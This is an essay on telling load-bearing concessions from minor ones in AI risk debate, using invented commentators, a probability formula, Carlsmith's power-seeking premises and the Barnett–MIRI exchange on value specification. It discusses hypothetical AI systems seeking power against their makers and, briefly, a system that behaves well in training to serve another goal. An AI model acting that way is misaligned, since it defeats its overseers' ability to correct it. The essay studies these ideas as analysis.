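# Telling load-bearing concessions from minor, flattering and conditional ones in AI risk commentary

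## What a concession is and why some matter more than others

Commentary on AI risk is the public argument over whether artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and what governments and companies should do about it. Researchers, company leaders, journalists and activists take part, some to warn and some to reassure, and nearly all of them make predictions. AI has changed fast enough that many of those predictions can already be checked, and a commentator whose prediction failed sometimes says so in public. Such an admission can undermine the commentator's whole view or leave it intact. Readers have trouble telling the difference because both kinds of admission may begin with "I was wrong".

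### Two commentators and five admissions

Take two invented commentators, both writing in 2023. Ruth Pell warns. She puts the chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe at 60 per cent, and she wants governments to stop companies from training larger systems. She gives three reasons:

- Within twenty years AI systems will outdo people at nearly all intellectual work.
- Nobody knows how to make AI systems dependably do what their makers intend, and nobody will work it out in time.
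- The harm has already started: by the end of 2025 most professional translators will have lost their work to AI.

Tom Garrick reassures. He thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible, and he wants lawmakers to leave AI to existing product-safety rules. His reasons:

- AI systems cannot carry a long task through unless a person checks each step, so a person will always be in a position to stop them.
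- Dangerous behaviour will show up in mild forms early on, and engineers will have time to fix it.
- Running costs will keep most firms from using AI before 2030.

By late 2026 both have had to take things back.

Garrick writes in a column: "I said these systems needed a person to check every step. They now work alone for a day at a time. That was my main reason for calling the risk negligible, and I have stopped calling it that." This concession is load-bearing because he has given up a claim that his conclusion depended on, and he has dropped the conclusion as well.

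Pell writes, "Most translators still have work. I got that wrong." This concession is peripheral. She keeps her estimate at 60 per cent, which is reasonable, since hardly anyone who feared uncontrollable machines based that fear on translators losing work.

At a conference, Pell says, "I told you 60 per cent. That was a mistake, and the mistake was timidity. I should have said 90." This is a flattering concession because the mistake she admits is having understated a thesis she still holds, and correcting it makes her conclusion stronger.

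Garrick says of running costs, "I was wrong about how quickly firms would take AI up. But nobody could have foreseen prices falling like that, and the economics behind my forecast was sound." This is an excusing concession, because he admits that the forecast failed but defends the reasoning behind it.

Pell also says, "Engineers have learned to make today's systems do more or less as they are told, and I said they wouldn't. None of it will work on systems cleverer than we are." This is a conditional concession. It concerns her second reason, which matters a great deal to her case, but she limits it to today's systems and excludes the cleverer ones she is worried about.

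Either side can make any kind of concession. Pell could announce that researchers had found a reliable way to control AI, and withdraw her call for a halt. Garrick could admit that he had been too patient with alarmists.

### The terms

A concession is a public statement by a commentator that something they earlier asserted or predicted was wrong or too strong. Privately changing one's mind or quietly dropping a claim doesn't count, and neither does granting a point one never disputed. For example, Pell would not be making a concession if she granted that AI will help doctors, because she never said otherwise.

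The conclusion is what the commentator wants the audience to believe or do. Pell has one of each, a probability and a policy. A claim is central if the conclusion would no longer follow, or would be much weaker, without it. This test applies only to the argument the commentator gave. Garrick may have unpublished grounds for optimism, but readers can only hold him to the ones he gave them.

The load of a claim is the difference between the conclusion's probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Load comes in degrees, so "central" and "peripheral" name the two ends of a scale.

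A load-bearing concession obliges the commentator to weaken or change the conclusion, whether or not they do so. Garrick could have admitted that AI systems work unsupervised and still called the risk negligible. The concession would have been just as load-bearing, and he would have needed a new argument for his conclusion.

### Why a novice would want admissions of error

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined how a novice, a reader who cannot judge the technical arguments directly, can decide whom to believe when two experts contradict each other. Much of what each expert says is what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the expert's conclusion. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can still use: how the experts' arguments fare against each other, agreement from other experts, credentials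 and other appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best of these, because a statement that is esoteric now can become plain to everyone later. For example, an ordinary person cannot say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up.

An admission of error seems to give novices an easy way to assess two items on Goldman's list, a commentator's track record and interests, though admitted error is not itself on the list. Few novices have time to collect a commentator's old predictions and score them, and a commentator who says "I got this wrong" has done a little of the scoring for them. The admission also seems to run against the speaker's interest, which makes it easier to believe than a boast.

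But Goldman warns in a footnote, drawing on the legal scholar Scott Brewer, that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where experts are well paid for a convincing one, as trial witnesses are. The same ought to hold for admissions, because once audiences reward people for saying "I was wrong", commentators have a reason to make admissions that do them little harm.

In AI risk commentary, the predictions that can be checked soonest tend to be about dates, products, prices and jobs. Pell's 60 per cent forecast can't be checked for decades, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to confirm it. Public admissions are therefore likely to concentrate on short-term claims, whether or not those claims are load-bearing.

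Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use such signs in the cases where they most need them. He accepts that Goldman's criteria separate reliable experts from unreliable ones, but argues that applying them in any depth takes expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared debater will seem to answer every objection, whether or not they are an industry shill. To judge whether a consensus is worth anything, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other's word. Levy thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which doesn't help someone who started out trusting the wrong people.

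His objection partly applies to concessions too. A novice can easily tell whether translators' jobs matter to Pell's argument, but may not be able to tell whether a concession about, say, a training method matters to a forecast of catastrophe. Goldman himself says that novices are badly placed to judge how far a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. But they can do part of the job without technical knowledge, such as comparing what Garrick concluded in 2023 with what he concludes now to see whether it changed.

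### Where the idea of load comes from

Philosophers of science have also faced this problem. Imre Lakatos's BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) described large scientific theories as having a "hard core" and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. In Newton's physics, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt includes assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light and which bodies are in the sky. When a planet departs from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and checks the assumptions in the belt, and may even propose an unseen planet whose pull would explain the discrepancy.

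Logic allows this. In the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the core and the belt together imply an observation that fails to appear, so something in the combination is false, but logic doesn't determine which part. The scientist chooses which part to give up, and Lakatos's rule for working inside a theory is to keep the core and revise the belt. Pell does the same with her forecast about translators. She based it on her general view of AI and some assumptions about how fast translation agencies would switch to it, and she gives up only the assumptions.

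Lakatos considered this legitimate. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and he thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. He objected to theories that only explain events after they happen. His example was Marxism, whose defenders, he said, explained each failed prediction after the fact and never made a striking new one that came true. By that standard, a long run of peripheral concessions with no successful predictions in between would be evidence against Pell, but a single one is not.

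The hard core is not quite the same as the central claim, though. People choose what to treat as the hard core, whereas a claim is central because the conclusion depends on it. A commentator can firmly defend a claim that hardly affects the conclusion, or concede in half a sentence one that supported most of it.

Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics fits concessions more closely in one respect. It discusses the conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. (A cube has 8, 12 and 6.) Some counterexamples refute a step in the proof but not the conjecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician must then find a new premise that does as much for the conclusion as the old one did. A commentator who gives up a central claim but keeps the conclusion also needs a replacement. Other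 counterexamples refute the conjecture itself. A picture frame breaks the rule, and one response is to restrict the rule to solids without holes, which saves it but makes it cover less. Enough of these restrictions would reduce the conjecture to the statement that the rule holds for every solid for which it holds, and conditional concessions can empty a claim in the same way.

The nearest idea in everyday argument is the "crux", a word that spread among people interested in AI risk partly through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose someone believes that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms, and also that uniforms blur the differences between rich and poor pupils. The second belief is a crux for the first if finding it false would be enough to make the person drop the first. Two people who disagree are supposed to look for a crux they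 share and argue about that. Otherwise one of them may spend ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed the other's mind. CFAR observes that people in ordinary disputes have an incentive to hide their cruxes, so that opponents attack the wrong beliefs. Commentators on AI have the same incentive, which is one reason their readers so often have to work out for themselves how much a concession matters.

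Gregory Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objected that shared cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people differ. A person's confidence on such questions usually comes from many considerations, and losing the most important one may lower that confidence without reversing their view. Two people can also agree on which way a consideration points but disagree about how far it should move them. Lewis seems right, at least for a question as broad as whether AI will end in catastrophe, and this is the reason for treating load as a quantity. CFAR's own account partly allows for his point, since it says a person might have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support their view. That person could sincerely concede three of them and not need to change their view until they conceded a fourth.

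The term "load-bearing" is familiar from planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar has planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning that events could plausibly overturn them. The distinction is useful for reading concessions. If a commentator has had to concede a claim, the claim was vulnerable, but it may not have been load-bearing.

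Discussions of AI safety have a related rule of good manners. If a critic says a safety scheme will fail because X will go wrong, and a researcher replies that X will be fine because of Y and Z, the researcher should flag Y and Z as claims the scheme now depends on, so that others can dispute them separately. If commentators did this in advance, their later concessions would be easy to interpret. A conclusion looks shakier when its premises are listed, however, so the fair remedy is to list the other side's premises too.

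### One admission, several kinds

The five kinds overlap. Garrick's remark about running costs is excusing, and also peripheral because his case that catastrophe was unlikely never depended on firms' budgets. He could have made the same excuse for his claim about supervision, saying that he was wrong but nobody saw it coming. That concession would be both excusing and load-bearing. The excuse would not rescue his conclusion, because AI systems would still be working unsupervised even if nobody could have foreseen the error.

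None of these labels accuses the speaker of bad faith. Pell's correction about translators is true, and she was right to make it. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the fall in prices, in which case Garrick's excuse is accurate. The confession of timidity may be an honest report of how she felt. The labels describe what an admission changes in the argument, whatever the speaker's motives. Lakatos took a similar view of scientists who stay with a failing theory in the hope of reviving it. "It is not dishonest", he said, provided they keep the record public. Pell meets that condition as long as she leaves the translator forecast where her readers can find it.

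## How to estimate how much of a conclusion rests on a claim

Pell's conclusion hardly moved when she gave up her forecast about translators. It would move a great deal if she gave up the claim that nobody will learn to control advanced AI in time. The two claims differ in load, which can be written as a formula. With C for the conclusion, q for the claim and P(C | q) for the probability of C if q is true:

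load = P(C | q) − P(C | not q)

Suppose Pell thinks catastrophe is 78 per cent likely if nobody learns to control AI in time and 6 per cent likely if somebody does. The claim that nobody will learn in time then has a load of 72 percentage points, the difference between the two. She might put catastrophe at 60.2 per cent if the translators lose their work and 59.2 per cent if they keep it, so the claim that they will lose it has a load of one point.

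### What a concession should cost

By the law of total probability, the probability of C is an average of the two conditional probabilities in that formula, weighted by how likely q is:

P(C) = P(q) × P(C | q) + (1 − P(q)) × P(C | not q)

Collecting the terms in P(q) gives:

P(C) = P(C | not q) + P(q) × load

If a commentator becomes less sure of q while the two conditional probabilities stay where they were, P(q) is the only thing on the right that changes. Therefore:

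fall in P(C) = load × fall in P(q)

Suppose Pell was initially 75 per cent sure that nobody would learn to control AI in time. Then her conclusion comes to 6 + 0.75 × 72 = 60 per cent, the figure she published. If good engineering lowers her estimate from 75 to 50 per cent, her conclusion should fall by 0.25 × 72 = 18 points, to 42 per cent. If she was 80 per cent sure about the translators, dropping that forecast altogether lowers her conclusion by 0.8 of a point.

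To judge a concession, a reader needs to know both how much of the conclusion rests on the claim and how far the commentator's confidence in the claim fell. "I was wrong" can describe a fall from 95 per cent to zero or from 40 per cent to 30.

The formula fails when the evidence that changed the commentator's mind about q also affects C in another way. If translators kept their work because AI turned out worse at language than Pell expected, that would also count against her claim that AI will soon outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. Her confidence in C should then fall by more than 0.8 of a point, and the explanation may account for more of the fall than the failed forecast does. If translators kept their work because clients like dealing with a person, nothing else in her argument needs to change.

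Commentators can also change the conditional probabilities. Pell did this when she granted that engineers could control today's systems but denied that their methods would work on cleverer ones. Suppose she is now 50 per cent sure of her original claim but still puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent. She then has to raise her estimate of catastrophe from 6 per cent to 42 per cent for the case where somebody does learn to control AI. She may have a good reason for that increase, but she needs to give it.

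### When every premise has to hold

Few commentators publish the numbers this calculation needs. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave one for every step of his argument. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was concerned with AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. His six premises all concern the period up to 2070:

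1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
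5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. Catastrophe: that loss will drastically reduce the value of any future open to humanity (95 per cent).

Carlsmith could multiply the figures because each is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. The running product is 65, 52, 20.8, 13.5, 5.4 and finally 5.1 per cent, which he reported as about 5. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises.

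He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he put in his low-end and high-end figures, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he didn't say there which premises he now thought more likely. Raising alignment difficulty from 40 to 80 per cent would have been enough to produce that rise, as would raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 57. The original figures are out of date, but they are still useful for seeing how a chain of premises behaves.

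If Carlsmith had conceded that he was too sure about catastrophe and lowered that probability from 95 to 85 per cent, his overall estimate would have fallen from 5.1 to 4.6 per cent, which he would still have rounded to 5. If he had instead lowered his probability for alignment difficulty from 40 to 10 per cent, the overall estimate would have fallen to 1.3 per cent.

Part of that contrast comes from the size of the cuts, since one is ten points and the other thirty. But a ten-point cut to alignment difficulty would still lower the total to 3.9 percent, more than twice the loss from the same cut to catastrophe. The load of a premise in this kind of chain is the product of the other five figures, which is 12.8 points for alignment difficulty and 5.4 for catastrophe. The premises with the lowest probabilities carry the most load, because cutting a premise shrinks the total by the same proportion,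 and ten points is a quarter of 40 but only about a tenth of 95.

However, if Carlsmith had found any one premise false, this route to catastrophe would have been ruled out. In a chain of premises, then, "I was too confident about this" and "this is false" can have very different consequences, so a reader should find out which the commentator means.

Some claims support several premises at once. Carlsmith's argument centres on instrumental convergence, the idea that capable planners will tend to want power whatever else they want, because power helps with most goals. This isn't one of his six numbered premises, but the premises about alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment all depend on it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, and that its leading defences don't establish one. If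 Carlsmith accepted this and halved his probabilities for those three premises, his total would fall to an eighth of its original value, about 0.6 per cent. A reader who looked only for concessions on the numbered premises could miss a concession on instrumental convergence.

### When there are several routes

Other arguments offer several routes to a conclusion, each sufficient on its own. A commentator might see three independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and give each a 30 per cent chance. The chance of escaping all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 66 per cent. If the commentator then concedes that one of the three is impossible, the chance of catastrophe is still 51 per cent.

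By the definition above, each route has a load of 49 points, since catastrophe is certain if the route comes about and 51 per cent likely if it doesn't. That is a far larger load than any premise in Carlsmith's chain has. But the commentator gave the route only a 30 per cent chance to begin with, so giving it up lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.30 × 49, or about 15 points. The conclusion keeps more than three-quarters of its probability, whereas giving up a premise in a chain would reduce it to zero.

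Each further concession lowers the estimate by more than the one before. Giving up one route lowers it by 15 points, giving up another lowers it by 21 more, and giving up the last removes the remaining 30. A commentator could truthfully say that the conclusion survives each of the first two concessions and still be left with less than half of the original estimate. Readers should therefore add up a commentator's concessions over the years as well as judge each one when it comes.

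All this assumes the routes are independent. If all three depended on the same mistake by the same company, they would be closer to a single route, and 66 per cent would have been too high from the start.

### Lewis's objection

Lewis, who thought shared cruxes rare, describes something like the argument with several routes. For example, he counts the existence of evil as a strong reason for atheism, but would expect to remain fairly sceptical about God if somebody persuaded him that the argument from evil failed.

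He also pointed out that a true crux limits how probable the conclusion can be. If Garrick would abandon his conclusion on finding q false, then P(C | not q) is close to zero, so his conclusion can't be much more probable than q. Lewis imagined someone who is 90 per cent sure that a tax rise would be bad and names the risk of recession as the crux, but is only 60 per cent sure that there would be a recession. Those probabilities are inconsistent with recession being a true crux, and the person probably has other reasons for disliking the tax. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes people named would fail this test, even among people CFAR regarded as good at finding them.

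A CFAR instructor replied that many reasons can still depend on one belief. He had many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science. If he learned that he was standing on the Moon, those reasons would all become irrelevant at once. Instrumental convergence has a similar role in Carlsmith's argument.

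For *Conditional Trees*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to find out which questions matter most to estimates of AI risk. They drew up 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 under different answers, which supplies the two conditional probabilities in the formula. Among questions due to be settled in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The panel was small, but the result suggests that some claims do strongly affect estimates of AI risk, and that the public mostly follows questions that have much less effect on them.

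Lewis's objection doesn't defeat the formula, because the formula gives the number of points by which a concession lowers confidence in a belief, whether the belief has twenty supports or one. The objection does count against anyone who declares a whole view refuted because one detail of a warning or a reassurance was wrong.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Another objection is to the numbers themselves, since people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers warning of AI catastrophe, makes this objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's figures he should then have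 had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent.

He identified three mistakes. People forget to assume, at each stage, that all the earlier stages have happened, or they assume it but don't revise their other beliefs enough. (A Trump who has won four stages is a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August.) They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95 per cent, so every added stage lowers the overall probability too much.

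Nate Soares made the same charge against the six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Carlsmith had also published a three-premise version that gave about 5 per cent, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to make the versions agree.

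Soares then tested himself and got 77 per cent with the three-premise version and 69 per cent with all six premises. The longer list lowered his estimate even though he thinks catastrophe very likely and was watching for the fallacy.

People who think catastrophe unlikely provide similar evidence. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reported that a group of superforecasters put the chance of all six premises of his argument being true at 1 per cent. Their figures for the separate premises, however, multiply to only 0.2 per cent. Some of that gap may come from using medians, since the medians for six premises needn't multiply to the median for the whole. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland reached 30 per cent and complained that the framing pulls readers towards low numbers. He thought it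 leads them to ask whether a particular system will take over, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that would.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Lifland | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65 | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Incentives | 80 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 58 | 75 | 90 |
| High-impact failures | 65 | 25 | 90 | 95 |
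| Disempowerment | 40 | 5 | 80 | 95 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 40 | 95 | 100 |
| Product (per cent) | 5.1 | 0.2 | 30 | 69 |
| Load of alignment difficulty (points) | 12.8 | 0.4 | 40 | 77 |

The last row matters most for reading concessions. The same premise has a load of less than half a point for the superforecasters and 77 points for Soares, because Soares thinks little else would prevent catastrophe. If both said that alignment had turned out to be easy, Soares would have to give up most of his conclusion, while the superforecasters would barely have to change theirs. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their optimism comes from the last three, especially disempowerment, and a concession there would change their conclusion far more.

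Defenders of staged estimates accept that the mistakes are real but deny that they are a reason to stop. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended his estimate of the chance that anyone frozen after death will be revived, an estimate Yudkowsky had called ridiculous. Kaufman pointed out that his figures were conditional and that he had wanted the answer to come out high. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and he thought this works much better than guessing the total. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one forecaster said that good forecasters often work this way too. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and going through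 the steps lowers their estimates.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you contains several separate claims, and merging them into one would hide that. The skill is in dividing an argument into claims that are actually separate. If a common factor links the premises, such as a general inability of governments to cope, he would make that factor a separate premise.

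Slicing can also make catastrophe look more likely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. Putting 99 per cent on each year sounds modest, but it implies a 63 per cent chance of extinction over a hundred years. Harms was criticising a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach 2.6 per cent while expressly allowing for the fallacy. Harms objected that saying "this assumes the earlier stages" doesn't protect people from the fallacy if they then fall back on a vague middling figure.

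The objection is a good reason to distrust totals like 5.1 per cent, and it affects loads as well. If Carlsmith's figures for the other premises were too low, so was the load he gave to alignment difficulty. The objection also affects concessions. If someone gives up a premise because an underlying fact was wrong, they should lower the probability of every other premise that fact supports. Changing only one number would understate how much the concession weakens the conclusion.

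A list of premises can also leave out the step that matters most. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) revised the 3.38 per cent estimate of AI catastrophe he had published a year earlier. He had worked through eleven claims to reach 37.5 per cent, then divided that by more than ten, partly because earlier prophecies of doom had failed and partly because superforecasters and AI developers seemed calm. In 2026 he changed several of the claims, which raised the 37.5 only to 42.2. He also said that most of the discount had been a mistake. He now gives the superforecasters' 0.88 per cent a weight of 60 per cent and his own 42.2 a weight of 40 per cent, which produces 17.42. If he had kept the old discount, his revised claims would have given around 4 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from changing the discount, a step outside the eleven claims that a reader could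 easily have overlooked.

### When nobody published numbers

Most commentary gives no probabilities, except perhaps for its conclusion. A reader can still roughly estimate how much the conclusion rests on a conceded claim by removing that claim from the argument. The reader starts with the piece in which the commentator originally argued for the conclusion, since later accounts of it may be kinder to the author. After writing down the conclusion, the reader crosses out the conceded claim and every sentence that depends on it. If the remaining text supports the conclusion as strongly as before, the concession was peripheral. If it supports only a weaker conclusion, or no longer reaches one, the claim was load-bearing.

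For example, Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe would be weaker without a sudden leap in AI abilities, but it would still reach its conclusion. Some writers treat such a leap as essential to the case for catastrophe. His report mentions it as one way society could fail to correct its mistakes in time, then explains how society could fail even if progress were gradual. Without the claim that alignment is difficult, however, the report would give no reason to expect people to deploy systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, and its later premises depend on that deployment.

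The same claim can be load-bearing in one text but not in another. Harms says the speed of the leap is "not load-bearing" in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It mattered somewhat to Robins. His estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a rogue system rose from 20 to 30 per cent after a year in which dangers had appeared gradually.

Deleting a claim shows what the argument looks like without it, but after a concession the reader usually knows something stronger, that the claim is false. The next step is to replace the claim with its opposite and read the piece again.

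Deleting a claim from Garrick's 2023 column does less damage than replacing it with its opposite. Without his statement that AI systems need a person to check every step, he can still argue that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild forms while engineers have time to fix it, so his conclusion looks weaker but not hopeless. If the column instead said that AI systems work alone for a day at a time, that argument would be weaker too, because mild misbehaviour is a useful warning only if somebody is there to notice it. If Pell's article were changed to say that most translators still have work, no other sentence would need to change.

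## Conceding a minor point, and disputes over what was central

Pell's admission about translators shows how a peripheral concession works. She picked a claim that mattered little to her argument and openly granted that it had failed. She let readers understand that her case rested on other things, and kept arguing for a halt.

Conceding a minor point is fine if the point really was minor. But the speaker is also claiming, often implicitly, that their case rested on other things, and that may be false. A reader who accepts this claim without checking it lets the speaker decide how much the error matters.

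Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, described a device called *concessio*, in which speakers seem to accept something damaging out of confidence in their case. One of his examples comes from Cicero's defence of Cluentius, who faced strong public hostility. Cicero conceded that this hostility could prevail at public meetings and asked only that it count for nothing in court, the one place where it could hurt his client.

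In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) concede a minor point while arguing against Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare AI training to evolution. They grant that both processes work by repeated adjustment towards some objective, but argue that the similarity more or less ends there. They had never denied this similarity, so granting it did not require them to retract anything.

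Rob Bensinger was a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of AI catastrophe for about two decades. In 2023, he wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, before it could match people at science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI, but denied that it made alignment look easier. He argued that it would do so only if they had once thought alignment was hard because computers were bad at language, which he said they had never thought.

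If he was right about what they used to think, the concession was peripheral. People argued at length about whether he was.

### What Barnett asked MIRI to concede

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment somewhat easier than they used to. His argument depends on separating three problems:

- getting an AI system to understand human values, somewhere inside it;
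- getting a specification of human values that people can inspect and use, such as a function that returns a verdict on any outcome they describe;
- getting an AI system to care about those values and act on them.

A system could solve the first problem without helping with the second, because it might lie about what it knew or keep quiet. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the second. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and it usually did what people meant when that differed from what they literally said. He thought developers could soon ask a better model whether an outcome was good and use the answer to train other systems. He expected such verdicts to be about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He said MIRI had presented both the second and third problems as hard, and the second was turning out to be easier.

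He was careful not to claim that GPT-4 cared about people, that the third problem was solved, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values. He later added a note at the top of the essay asking readers, above all, not to take away the last of these claims.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said that getting something into a system's preferences was a different task from getting it into the system's predictions. He wrote that progress on prediction helped only in the sense that smooth ball-bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

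Barnett complained that he had never said MIRI held the view Yudkowsky was denying. Someone else pointed out that remarks about superintelligence did not apply to GPT-4. Both objections seem right. Some other replies addressed Barnett's argument more directly.

Soares argued that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is the easy part of specifying values. Anyone can work out that Alice, who is in labour and whose car has a flat tyre, needs an ambulance. The hard part is naming a goal that would still be good after a far more capable system had pursued it as far as possible. Even so, he put choosing a goal, hard part included, at less than a fifth of the alignment problem. He thought most of the difficulty lay in aiming a powerful system at any chosen goal.

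Bensinger explained why he expected training to produce systems with accurate beliefs but the wrong preferences. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, so training tends to correct them, but a system with the wrong preferences can predict just as well as one with the right ones. A critic replied that developers decide what training punishes, and can punish bad conduct as thoroughly as false belief. Bensinger answered that a system might behave well in training because it had worked out that good behaviour served some other goal, in which case training would have no bad conduct to correct.

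MIRI's defenders also asked what is gained from a model that gives sound moral verdicts, since people can already give them. A developer could always have told a machine to phone a stranger and ask what was good, and nobody thinks that would have solved alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a model can judge millions of cases during training. This seems to me the best reply for Barnett's side. It shows that the specification is useful, but gives little evidence about whether a system trained on it would come to care.

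Part of the dispute is about how much the concession matters, and both sides could be right about that. Suppose a good outcome requires both a usable specification of human values and a way to make AI systems pursue it. Someone who gives the first a 50 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent puts the chance of a good outcome at 5 per cent. If the specification then turns out to be easy, that chance doubles to 10 per cent, which is the kind of improvement Barnett wanted MIRI to admit. But the chance of failure falls only from 95 to 90 per cent, so the warning is still justified. Someone who gave the second part 60 per cent would see the chance of a good outcome rise from 30 to 60 per cent, and would have to change their overall argument.

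Yudkowsky also counted the central place of language models in recent progress as a small reason for hope, and the rise of deep learning, whose products nobody can read, as a much larger reason against it. His concession about language models may be sincere, but it came with a bigger adjustment in the opposite direction.

### What the older texts settle

Both sides appealed to what MIRI's authors had written years before. They fought most over Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man in a wheelchair owns a device that brings about any outcome he specifies. He asks for his mother, who is inside a burning building, to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

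Barnett took the story's point to be that it is hard to put everything you care about into the wish. On that reading, GPT-4 is relevant because it fills in such things without prompting. But the device in the story cannot take requests in English and has no mind. The story therefore shows that Yudkowsky thought a safe goal had to contain a great deal of information. It leaves open whether he thought an AI could learn that information, and how hard it would be to turn it into a goal.

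Both sides quoted Soares's 2016 paper on value learning. Barnett cited the remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". Soares cited the abstract, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". The two statements are compatible, since Soares thought that extracting preferences and getting a machine to act as intended were both hard.

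MIRI's best evidence is its technical agenda. In the 2017 version, its researchers wrote that building a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would not be sufficient. They pointed out that people understand that sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. Bensinger traced the point to the first version, from 2014. MIRI was therefore distinguishing between knowing the intended goals and caring about them years before GPT-4, and did not invent the distinction to escape an awkward result.

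Barnett's best evidence is a talk Soares gave in 2017. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. The first problem he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the system to the result. These remarks are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement, late in the 2023 exchange, that MIRI had never considered a usable specification of values an important part of the problem. Bensinger said the cauldron had illustrated a gap in theory, since nobody could write down a simple formal goal that would get a bucket filled without side effects, but an audience in 2017 could easily have missed that.

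So the record supports MIRI's point that its authors had long said understanding would not be enough. It also supports Barnett's point that they had told the public that specifying values was a serious difficulty, and had used it to explain why people should worry. None of the texts puts a number on either difficulty, so they can't show how far the authors' estimates should have moved.

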